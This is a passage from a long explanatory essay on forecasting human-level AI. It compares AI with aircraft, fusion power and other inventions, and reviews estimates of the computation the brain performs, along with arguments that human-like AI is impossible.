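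The formula does not cover balance, and Kokotajlo made a mistake about it. He wanted to show that very simple designs would work if engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight. His example was a U-shaped craft with a helicopter rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity meant to keep it upright. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not do this. A weight on a string swings back because the string hangs from a fixed point, but the rotors are attached to the craft, so their push tilts with it. Gravity pulls on the centre of mass, so it cannot turn the craft around that point. The craft would slide sideways and keep tipping. Kokotajlo accepted the correction and later conceded that his example had worked against his point.

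A weaker form of his general claim holds. Spare power lets a designer add large tail surfaces that steady an aircraft, or accept a heavier and stronger frame. Langley's small models flew stably with nobody aboard, as the magazine Flying notes, so some kinds of balance do not need a pilot's skill. Small drones with four rotors are now cheap and easy to fly, partly because of strong motors but also because their sensors and processors detect and correct each tilt many times a second. No amount of engine power would have provided those sensors and processors in 1903.

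Extra power makes some parts of a design problem easier but not others. For AI, the equivalent of engine power is computing power, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that something like control is still missing. The same suspicion about flight would have been correct in 1895, when no one could yet control an aeroplane. But it would have been a poor reason to expect a long delay, since the Wrights solved the problem about three years after identifying it. Most other experimenters had given control a lower priority, and that may have delayed flight more than the difficulty of the problem did.

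### Energy use

Kokotajlo also says that aeroplanes did not need anything like the energy efficiency of birds. Readers can check this against *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group multiplied the mass of each animal or aircraft by the distance it covered and divided by the energy it used. A higher score means the same energy carries more mass, or carries it further.

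| Animal or aircraft | Kilogram-metres per joule | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.39–0.83 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.022–0.061 |

The Wright Flyer was about one-fiftieth as efficient as an albatross and one-fifth as efficient as a butterfly. It could still fly because its builders supplied it with petrol, so it did not have to find its own food as a bird does. Later aircraft closed most of the gap. A 747 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, which makes it more efficient than a butterfly and puts it within a factor of four of an albatross.

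Even that factor of four may have little to do with the albatross's body. Fernandez (2020) calculated the bird's score by dividing a typical speed of 12 metres per second by the energy it burns. That speed depends heavily on favourable winds, and the calculation leaves out the wind's energy. MacKay's chapter gives the albatross a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and an early 747 a ratio of 18, so the two are nearly equal aerodynamically. Birds that flap more may do worse than jets. The transport blog Greater Auckland reports 7.5 kilojoules per kilogram per kilometre for a pigeon, or about 0.13 on the same scale, though a blog's account of a talk is weak evidence.

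*flights of wonder*, a post about the original comparison, summed it up as "Evolution mostly won". In 2022, AI Impacts reversed that verdict for mass carried after adding a solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, with a score of 112, about 50 times the albatross's. This score is almost certainly far too high. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres that the drone flew in 26 days by the energy in a single charge of its batteries, although the sun could recharge them every day. If the drone used one full charge each night, its score would fall to about 4.3, and even that score leaves out the sunlight that powered its motors by day. On these numbers, the best machine and the best bird are too close to rank.

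### Where birds are still ahead

Small animals fly much further than aircraft on a given amount of energy, because they weigh so little. A monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. Birds also take off from branches, heal their own wings and reproduce, and no aircraft does all three.

Biologists understand how birds soar but are still working out the details. An albatross climbs from the slow air near the sea into faster wind above, then turns and dives back down, gaining speed from the difference in wind. ACAP's *Albatrosses in flight use wind and waves differently in two hemispheres* describes a 2026 paper in which Maywar and colleagues found that albatrosses in the North Pacific met higher swells than those in the Southern Ocean and probably drew more energy from the wind over the waves. Radio-controlled gliders use a similar method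 behind mountain ridges and can exceed 500 miles per hour without an engine. Engineers still borrow from birds, too. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features that might improve aircraft, such as tiny grooves on feathers that reduce drag.

Flapping aircraft that could carry a person took much longer to develop than fixed-wing ones. Small flapping models powered by rubber bands flew in the 1870s, but carrying a person is far harder. In 2006 a piloted flapping aircraft from the University of Toronto flew for 14 seconds, with help from a small jet engine. Four years later a team from the same university kept a human-powered one, the Snowbird, in the air for about 19 seconds after a car towed it up. If flying people had required flapping wings, Longs would have been right to expect a delay of a century or more.

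## How far comparisons with other inventions can be trusted

One invention cannot show what usually happens when engineers try to do something that nature already does. A sceptic can respond to the example of the aeroplane with that of nuclear fusion. Fusion powers the sun, and physicists have known since the 1950s what a reactor must achieve, but no fusion power plant exists. Anyone who uses either example to forecast AI has to explain why AI should follow the same course.

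### What makes an analogy strong

In an argument from analogy, the arguer starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as". Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

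The philosopher Mary Hesse set stricter conditions in 1966. The two things must resemble each other in observable ways, and the features they share must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. There must also be no known difference between them that removes something essential to that connection. For example, physicists who studied heat learned a great deal by comparing it to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, can be created and destroyed.

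Her causal condition would exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to pointed rods. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases. It requires some clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent this.

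*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that words such as "critical" and "relevant" remain ambiguous in Bartha's account. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule will work and thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the things compared. But Norton and Bartha would both ask why flight turned out as it did and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

People draw two conclusions from flight. The more modest and better supported one is that a machine can do the useful part of an animal's job without most of the animal's parts. This was true of wings because moving air pushes up on a suitable wing whether or not it has feathers. The equivalent claim about intelligence is that it depends on the computation and not on the cells that carry it out. Chatbots are some evidence for this, since they converse without neurons, but nobody can write down the computation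 behind human thought the way engineers can write down the forces on a wing.

The bolder conclusion is that a machine arrives soon after some key resource reaches the level found in nature. For flight, the connection is again physical, because an aircraft of a given weight and shape needs a certain amount of power to stay up. Computing power is also connected to ability, since larger networks trained on more text predict text better, and the improvement is fairly regular. But no equation gives the amount of computing that human-level work requires, and using the brain's size to estimate it is a guess. The comparison with flight therefore gives some reason to watch computing power, but not to expect human-level AI when it reaches a particular amount.

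### Nuclear fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in the 1950s what a useful reactor would need. The important variables are the density of the fuel, its temperature and how long it holds its heat, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain how they determine the energy gain:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

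Q first exceeded one on 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached 1.5. The facility reached 4.13 in April 2025, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). Machines that hold the fuel with magnets have never reached a Q of one. The best result from a tokamak, the most developed machine of this kind, is about two-thirds, from 1997.

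A forecaster who tracked progress in fusion by a single number could have been badly misled. Physicists often compare experiments by multiplying density, temperature and confinement time. One experiment at Sandia National Laboratories achieved a product that would have been high enough for a Q of one if the fuel had been at about 230 million degrees, but it was at about 30 million. Longer confinement can make up for lower density, but neither longer confinement nor higher density can make up for a temperature that is too low. Forecasts of AI that combine network size and training time into one total could hide a similar problem.

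Even an experiment with a high Q is far from being a power plant. The 2022 experiment released 3.15 megajoules, less than 1% of the roughly 422 megajoules of electricity its lasers consumed, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility used, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Engineers also need materials that survive the heat and radiation, and a way to make enough tritium, the rare form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel.

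Investors remain optimistic, and put a record $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026. The chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems told Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, that the company had built about 80% of its demonstration machine, SPARC, by August. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that SPARC will start operating within months and is designed to reach a Q above ten. Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that it has begun to hedge.

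Publicly funded scientists expect a longer wait. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international project ITER, rules out a grid connection within five to ten years. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, expects a pilot plant by the late 2030s and a commercial one around mid-century. If Cowley is right, commercial fusion will arrive nearly a century after Lawson's calculation and almost three decades after Q first exceeded one. A technology can therefore take decades to develop even when scientists know that it is possible and which variables matter.

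How far each machine had to surpass nature best explains the delay in fusion power. The Wrights' aeroplane was about fifty times less energy-efficient than an albatross but still flew. A fusion power plant has to produce far more power per cubic metre than the sun, which is powerful only because it is enormous. Each cubic metre of the sun's core produces about 280 watts, roughly a fifth of the heat that the same volume of resting human bodies gives off. A reactor chamber of 1,000 cubic metres that merely matched the sun would produce enough heat for about a hundred kettles. Human-level AI lies between these cases because it has to match the brain's abilities but not surpass them.

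Another difference makes AI look more like flight than fusion. Fusion companies have nothing to sell until their machines are almost fully working. Bécoulet expects substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds, and told the Financial Times that "you cannot sell anything" from an intermittent source. AI companies already sell systems that fall short of people in many ways, and can spend the income on better ones.

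Experiments in fusion are also slow. ITER's 2016 plan called for a first brief test in 2025, but ITER (2024) moved the start of research to 2034 and the use of deuterium-tritium fuel to 2039. The Wrights, by contrast, made hundreds of glides in the autumn of 1902 alone. An AI researcher can train a small network in an afternoon, although the largest training runs take months and cost far more. If AI's remaining problems appear only in the largest networks, progress could start to resemble fusion's.

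### How intelligence differs from flight

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, while human-level intelligence evolved once. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought this might make intelligence harder to build than a flying machine. The difference is some evidence for that, because several separate origins suggest that there are several workable designs, and an engineer is more likely to find one of many than the only one.

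The fact that human-level intelligence evolved only once is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it seems. Even if the step were fairly easy, the first species to take it would be alone unless another did so at nearly the same time. The long wait is stronger evidence, since animals with brains had existed for about 500 million years, but the disadvantages of a large brain could explain much of that wait. People can also find it easy to make things that evolution rarely produces, such as wheels, which no animal has. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen seems to have evolved only once, yet engineers have found another way to use sunlight.

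Progress was also easier to judge in flight than it is in AI. The Wrights could see within seconds whether a glider stayed up, but intelligence has no single measure, and a system can do well on an exam yet fail at the job the exam was meant to represent. The dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra is AGI shows this difficulty.

However, AI developers can often make progress without a test of intelligence as a whole. Training a language model requires only a score for each predicted token, and a computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming. Developers get much less feedback on work whose quality takes months to judge, such as running a laboratory or a company. The test for flight was not perfectly clear either, since historians do not count Maxim's uncontrolled lift-off as the first aeroplane flight.

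The most serious difference is in what counts as success. People counted the aeroplane as a success because it flew, and did not require it to do everything a bird does. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) points out that aircraft could carry hundreds of people across the Pacific but could not replace the carrier pigeon for delivering one small parcel until drones arrived. But human-level AI has to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The equivalent goal for the Wrights would have been a machine that did nearly everything birds do in the air, including catching insects and landing on a twig, which no single aircraft can do more than 120 years after their first flight.

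The history of flight is a better precedent for the early arrival of transformative AI than for that of human-level AI. Aircraft changed war and travel even though they could not land on a twig as a pigeon can, and transformative AI likewise need not match people at everything. A forecaster who uses flight to argue that human-level AI will arrive early needs a further reason to think that no important human ability will lag behind the rest.

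### Cameras, pumps and other cases

Other inventions with natural counterparts took very different amounts of time, and whether they have overtaken nature depends on what one measures.

| Invention and counterpart | First useful | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and eye | 1839, when Daguerre's process became public | Ahead by 1878 on speed, when Muybridge's photographs showed how a galloping horse moves its legs |
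| Ammonia factory and soil bacteria | 1913, at Oppau in Germany | About level by the 2000s with all microbes on land, on nitrogen captured per year |
| Solar cell and leaf | 1958, on a satellite | Ahead in 1954 on the share of sunlight turned into usable energy: 6%, against 1–2% for a typical crop |
| Mechanical pump and heart | 1953, during heart surgery | Ahead for centuries on volume pumped, but still behind on years of work inside a body |
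| Walking robot and legs | About 2020, for inspecting industrial sites | Level with people in 2005 on energy used per distance on a flat floor, but probably still behind animals on rough ground |

The ammonia factory is the closest of these to what Kokotajlo imagines for AI. Soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, using an enzyme that nobody had identified by 1913. The engineers at Oppau used a metal catalyst, several hundred degrees of heat and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Their process was cruder than the bacteria's and needed heavy equipment, but it supplied farmers with fertiliser.

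That approach helps much less with building an artificial heart. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines in the early 1700s, but an artificial heart also has to fit in a chest, avoid damaging blood and run without repair. A natural heart beats about two and a half billion times in a lifetime. The first patient to receive a permanent artificial heart, in 1982, lived for 112 days, and artificial hearts are still used mainly to keep people alive until a transplant.

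These cases suggest that engineers succeed sooner when they can choose where a machine works and supply whatever it needs. An AI that does intellectual work from a data centre is in that position, like the ammonia factory. A household robot is more like the artificial heart. But five cases picked for their variety are too few to establish a rule, and a different five might have suggested a different one.

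Solar cells also show that a machine can outperform nature long before it matters much to the economy. Bell Laboratories' 1954 cell was already more efficient than a leaf, but for decades solar panels were too expensive for most uses. According to TechSpot, they cost $6 per watt in 2000 and 12 cents in 2026. Unlike a panel, a leaf also stores its energy and builds itself.

### How the choice of cases decides the lesson

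A list of inventions leaves out what nobody has managed to invent. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. Some bacteria copy themselves in about twenty minutes, but no engineer has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Anyone who studies only finished inventions will miss cases like this and conclude that nature is easier to match than it is.

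The starting date matters as much. Photography took about two decades from Nicéphore Niépce's experiments around 1816 to the public release of Daguerre's process, but more than a century if we start in the 1720s. By then, chemists knew that light darkens silver salts, and artists were using dark boxes that projected an image through a lens. Fusion also looks quick if success means only a large release of energy, because the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, before Lawson had published his calculation.

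One extra case can change the result of even a careful comparison. In 2020, AI Impacts compared nine flying machines with two animals and found the best animal 3,000 to 20,000 times ahead on distance travelled per unit of energy. When it added a solar-powered drone in 2022, the lead fell to about 200 times. AI Impacts probably overrated the drone, but adding one well-chosen machine could have changed the result even without an error.

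Kokotajlo asked for a more thorough study of attempts to design things with an obvious biological counterpart. He thought that if flight proved typical, this would be strong evidence for early AI. Nobody appears to have done the study. AI Impacts planned its work on flight as part of a wider comparison between engineers and evolution, but its published comparisons seem to cover only flight. The funder Open Philanthropy compared a range of evolved and designed systems for a forecast of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Open Philanthropy assumed AI would do ten times worse than nature.

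Both projects compared how well machines and organisms perform. Neither measured how many years engineers need once they have the main resource, which is what Kokotajlo wanted to know. A fair survey would have to choose its cases before looking at how they turned out, perhaps by listing what organisms can do from a biology textbook. It would also have to use the same rule in every case for when to start counting the years, and include attempts that are still failing.

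## How much of the brain's complexity must be reproduced

Other inventions show that a machine can often do without most of an organism's parts. Aeroplanes, for example, have wings but no feathers. But we can't tell from these inventions which parts of the brain an AI would need. Some sceptics avoid this problem by estimating how much calculation a computer would need to simulate a whole brain, and conclude that no computer will manage it for a very long time. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a computer does each second.

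### An estimate of 10²¹

In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that a computer would need at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thought earlier estimates were too low because they treated a neuron as a simple switch. The arms on which a neuron receives signals, called dendrites, can produce electrical spikes of their own, and he argued that this makes a single neuron resemble a small image-recognition network. His calculation was

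8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10¹⁰ | Neurons in the brain |
| 200 | Times each neuron fires per second |
| 10,000 × 5 | Synapses on each neuron, times five steps of recent history |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | Branches on each dendrite, times dendrites on each neuron, times five steps of history again |

The five steps are based on the 80 to 200 milliseconds people usually take to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

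Dettmers estimated that the fastest computer of July 2013 managed 0.58×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on practical work, falling short by a factor of nearly two million. He also thought that official speed ratings overstated supercomputers' performance. Their processors spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and neural networks need to move unusually large amounts of data between processors. He therefore thought that a technological singularity, in which machines overtake human intelligence, was unlikely this century.

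The hardware has grown faster than that. One Nvidia H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at its peak. A million of them could in theory reach 10²¹, roughly the capacity of the largest data centres of 2026. These data centres achieve less in practice, for the reasons Dettmers gave, and he has since made a separate argument about the physical limits of chips. But even if his estimate of the brain is right, there is no longer much reason to accept his conclusion about the century.

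### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, recommended the post highly but replied in 2021 that he thought its estimate was wrong, mainly because of the multiplication in the last two brackets. Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 dendritic branches assumes a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, or 2.5 million for each neuron. But each synapse sits on only one branch, so a computer could add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 calculations. That change alone makes the estimate about 240 times smaller.

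Byrnes objected to the steps of history for a similar reason. The two fives produce 25 combinations of past moments for every pairing. But a simulation can store a few numbers describing the neuron's present state and update them as signals arrive, much as a bank keeps a balance instead of adding up every past transaction. That saves a factor of up to 25. At any moment, most synapses have been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, and skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. All of Byrnes's changes together lower the estimate by a factor of about 60,000, which he rounded to 50,000.

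He asked readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and call the result his estimate, because he was arguing only that nobody had shown 10²¹ to be necessary. In December 2025 he added a note that he had written the reply when he was new to neuroscience and no longer endorsed many details of its opening section. But he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the 10²¹ figure.

The original post gives him some support. Dettmers mentions that brain simulations already update neurons step by step with a method that takes little computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. Dettmers chose a method that takes much more computation because he believed that a network could not learn with the first one, and this choice accounts for part of his total.

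The multiplication also gives great weight to the Purkinje neurons of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. There are about 100 million of them, and Dettmers assumes that each has 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches apiece. His formula then gives 5×10²⁰ FLOP/s for these cells, so about one in 860 of the brain's neurons accounts for nearly half of the total. He accepts that the cerebellum does almost all the computation, but he also writes that the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, carries out almost all the important functions. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily, slurred her speech and had a mild intellectual disability, but she had married and had a daughter. A machine for intellectual work may not need most of the operations in this estimate.

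### How much would be enough

The most thorough study of the question is by Joseph Carlsmith (2020), who wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries between one signal every ten seconds and one signal a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is

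(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Much of the difference from 10²¹ comes from the firing rate. Some neurons fire hundreds of times a second, but an average of 200 is far too high, because a brain that active would need much more than 20 watts.

Carlsmith also checked this range by scaling up from the computing that machines use to imitate the work of particular parts of the brain, such as the retina or the areas that recognise objects. He trusted these results less, because nobody knows how closely the machines match those parts or how typical those parts are of the rest of the brain. He also briefly discussed how fast information moves between the brain's parts.

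Another check comes from the physical law that erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the limit on the brain's operations per second. An estimate of 10²¹ would put the brain within a factor of seven of that limit, which would be very surprising. The check is not conclusive, and Carlsmith does not treat it as if it were. A computer may need many operations to imitate a process in a cell that involves no computing, just as it needs many to imitate a splash of water.

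Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. These are cautious guesses by a philosopher, who says that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Their answers often depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from a simple model of the neuron and wouldn't add detail without evidence that it mattered, while others started from all the biology and wanted evidence before leaving anything out.

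Both estimates leave out a lot of biology. Dettmers lists support cells, direct electrical links between neurons, and changes in which genes a neuron uses, and he calls 10²¹ a lower bound because he did not count them. Many of these processes are slow, though. He writes that a neuron's internal chemistry responds to demands over minutes to hours, and updating a quantity once a minute takes a computer very little work. This saving disappears if the details of the chemistry matter. By his count, a human cell contains about 10 billion proteins. Tracking each one separately in 86 billion neurons, with one operation per protein per second, would take nearly 10²¹ operations per second. No known result suggests that thinking depends on the position of individual proteins, but nobody has ruled it out.

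### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose, all the same, that a faithful simulation of a brain really did take 10²¹ FLOP/s. The simulation could do everything the brain does, so the cheapest program with the same abilities would cost that much or less:

cost of the cheapest program ≤ cost of simulating the brain

This is an upper bound. To show that human-level AI is out of reach, a sceptic needs a lower bound, which means proving that no program of any design could manage with less computing. The gap between the two bounds can be huge. For example, a person may take ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating the person's brain for those ten seconds would take 10¹⁶ operations, while a calculator gets the same answer with a handful.

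Firm lower bounds on the computing needed to match human abilities are very hard to find. A machine that matches people at everything must do arithmetic at least as fast as a person with a pencil, but that takes perhaps one operation a second, so this bound rules out almost nothing. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is required.

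Dettmers called it arrogant to think that programmers will find better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows what those are. Natural selection strongly favours efficiency in an organ that uses so much energy, and the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, each suited to its task. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could build a much more efficient brain out of cells, but a weaker reason to doubt that a program could do the same work with less computation on chips, which have different limits. A neuron can fire at most several hundred times a second, so a brain cannot use one small circuit for millions of steps in a row, as a computer does.

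Existing programs give a rough idea of how much less computation AI can need than the 2015 estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with a trillion parameters needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of that estimate, to write fluent prose and working code at 50 tokens per second. It does not do everything a brain does. Dettmers made that point about the image-recognition programs of his day, which could name an unfamiliar plant but could not judge from its appearance how much water it needed. The comparison therefore does not show how much computation human-level AI will need, but it does show that writing prose and code, which people also use their brains to do, does not require 10²¹ FLOP/s.

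He also partly accepted the comparison with aircraft. He agreed that a machine need not copy every detail of the brain, but asked, "Where do we draw the line?" Experiments on single neurons are one way to look for an answer.

### How much one neuron does

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the best-known result on the sceptics' side. They took a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random signals, and trained artificial networks to predict to the nearest millisecond when the neuron would fire. They needed networks of five to eight layers, with roughly a thousand units. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor's effect on the dendrites.

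Their network had about ten million parameters and ran a thousand times a second, which comes to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, the total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same figure Dettmers reached by a quite different method.

In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had only about 8,000 parameters. The earlier network had looked back over a long stretch of past signals at every step. The new model instead updated a set of slowly fading memories, as Byrnes had proposed. Spieler's team trained it successfully, which Dettmers had thought impossible for methods of that kind. If every neuron needed that much computation, the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

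That is still about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, so the sceptics are partly right, because a neuron does more than add up its inputs. But 10¹⁸ comes from treating every neuron as if it were as intricate as a large cortical one. By Dettmers's own figures, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each. Both teams also set out to copy everything the simulated neuron did in response to random signals, and a living brain may use only some of that behaviour. Byrnes mentions a theory in which the dendrites of large cortical neurons do little more than combine a few AND and OR conditions.

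### The size of the genome

Writers who expect AI early often answer the argument from complexity by pointing to the small size of the genome, as Cannell did. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. A full wiring diagram of the brain would need about 36 bits per synapse to record which of 86 billion neurons is on the other side. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 3.6×10¹⁵ bits, or about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Genes therefore cannot specify the wiring connection by connection, a limit that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019.

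In 2010, the futurist Ray Kurzweil took the argument further by estimating that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes and that about half of that concerned the brain, which he compared to a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for switching genes on and off, not a design for the brain. A brain emerges as cells push, signal and respond to one another over months of development. A programmer who had only the sequence would also need to know how proteins fold and interact, which isn't written in the genome.

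Myers was right that nobody can read the genome as a program for intelligence. His objection is less effective against the more modest claim that the brain's initial design is compact. Proteins fold by the same physics in the liver as in the brain, so folding cannot be what makes a brain intelligent. Experience adds a vast amount of information to the brain after birth, but training does the same for an artificial network, which starts from a short program and can end with hundreds of gigabytes of parameters.

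The genome's compactness is some evidence that people could write down a design for a learning machine as capable as a brain. It is not evidence about how many FLOP/s the machine would need, since even a few lines of code can keep a supercomputer busy for a year. It is also only weak evidence about how soon anyone will find the design, because a compact design can still be hard to find, and natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's.

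### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Two groups of sceptics think that no amount of computing would help. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, so large cases soon need astronomical resources. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like program exists, but dispute that anyone could find it by training.

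They imagine an engineer with perfect data and any learning method, present or future. The engineer may collect examples of situations and of how people respond to them, and must then produce a program A that does slightly better than guessing:

P(A gives a human-like response) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible responses, and Bₛ is the set of responses a person might give in situation s. The size of Bₛ divided by the size of B is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε can be tiny, and the method does not have to succeed every time it runs.

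The proof relies on a puzzle in which a solver receives examples of inputs labelled yes or no and is promised that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable under standard but unproven assumptions. If the engineer had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test whether the resulting program labelled new ones better than chance. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

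The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified the gap in this reasoning in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, including one designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one particular source, with a lot of structure. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges and objects. The theorem shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It leaves open whether some method can learn how people behave.

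The same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can repair it without a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. A repaired version would also have to allow for the built-in assumptions that make a method good at one kind of data. He does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable.

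Ordinary experience supports the same conclusion. Language models are trained on text, which is a sample of human behaviour, and they predict it far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such evidence that AI looks human-like only in lenient tests and fails rigorous ones. Many of these failures are real, but their theorem concerns a standard so low that a system can fail many rigorous tests and still meet it. Children also learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. If inherited assumptions make that possible for a child, engineers may be able to build useful assumptions into a machine.

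In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, that process would have succeeded only by exponentially unlikely luck. He concedes that such luck is possible, since anyone asking the question must live on a planet where it happened.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

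The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, base their case on the mathematics of complex systems. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which reduce to these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
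3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean something more specific than a thing with many interacting parts. In his review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features of such a system. Its parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Averages over its past do not predict its future, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can lead to a large one later. The weather is an example. Smith told the University at Buffalo (*New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022) that overcoming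 these barriers would take a mathematical revolution "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus".

Step 2 is the weakest. Simon points out that meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a particular storm at sea will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, copying one person's mind exactly might require the sort of prediction that chaos rules out, but building a system with human-level intelligence would not, because the system would not have to do what any particular brain would have done next.

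Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings, such as markets and other people, and that a machine could do so only with accurate models of them. Simon doubts that people cope so well, because nobody can reliably predict a market crash or a storm, and the best tools for predicting storms are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for people, they may be enough for machines. Rapaport makes a similar argument about driving. People drive without any mathematical guarantee of safety, so a self-driving car needs only to have fewer serious accidents than they do.

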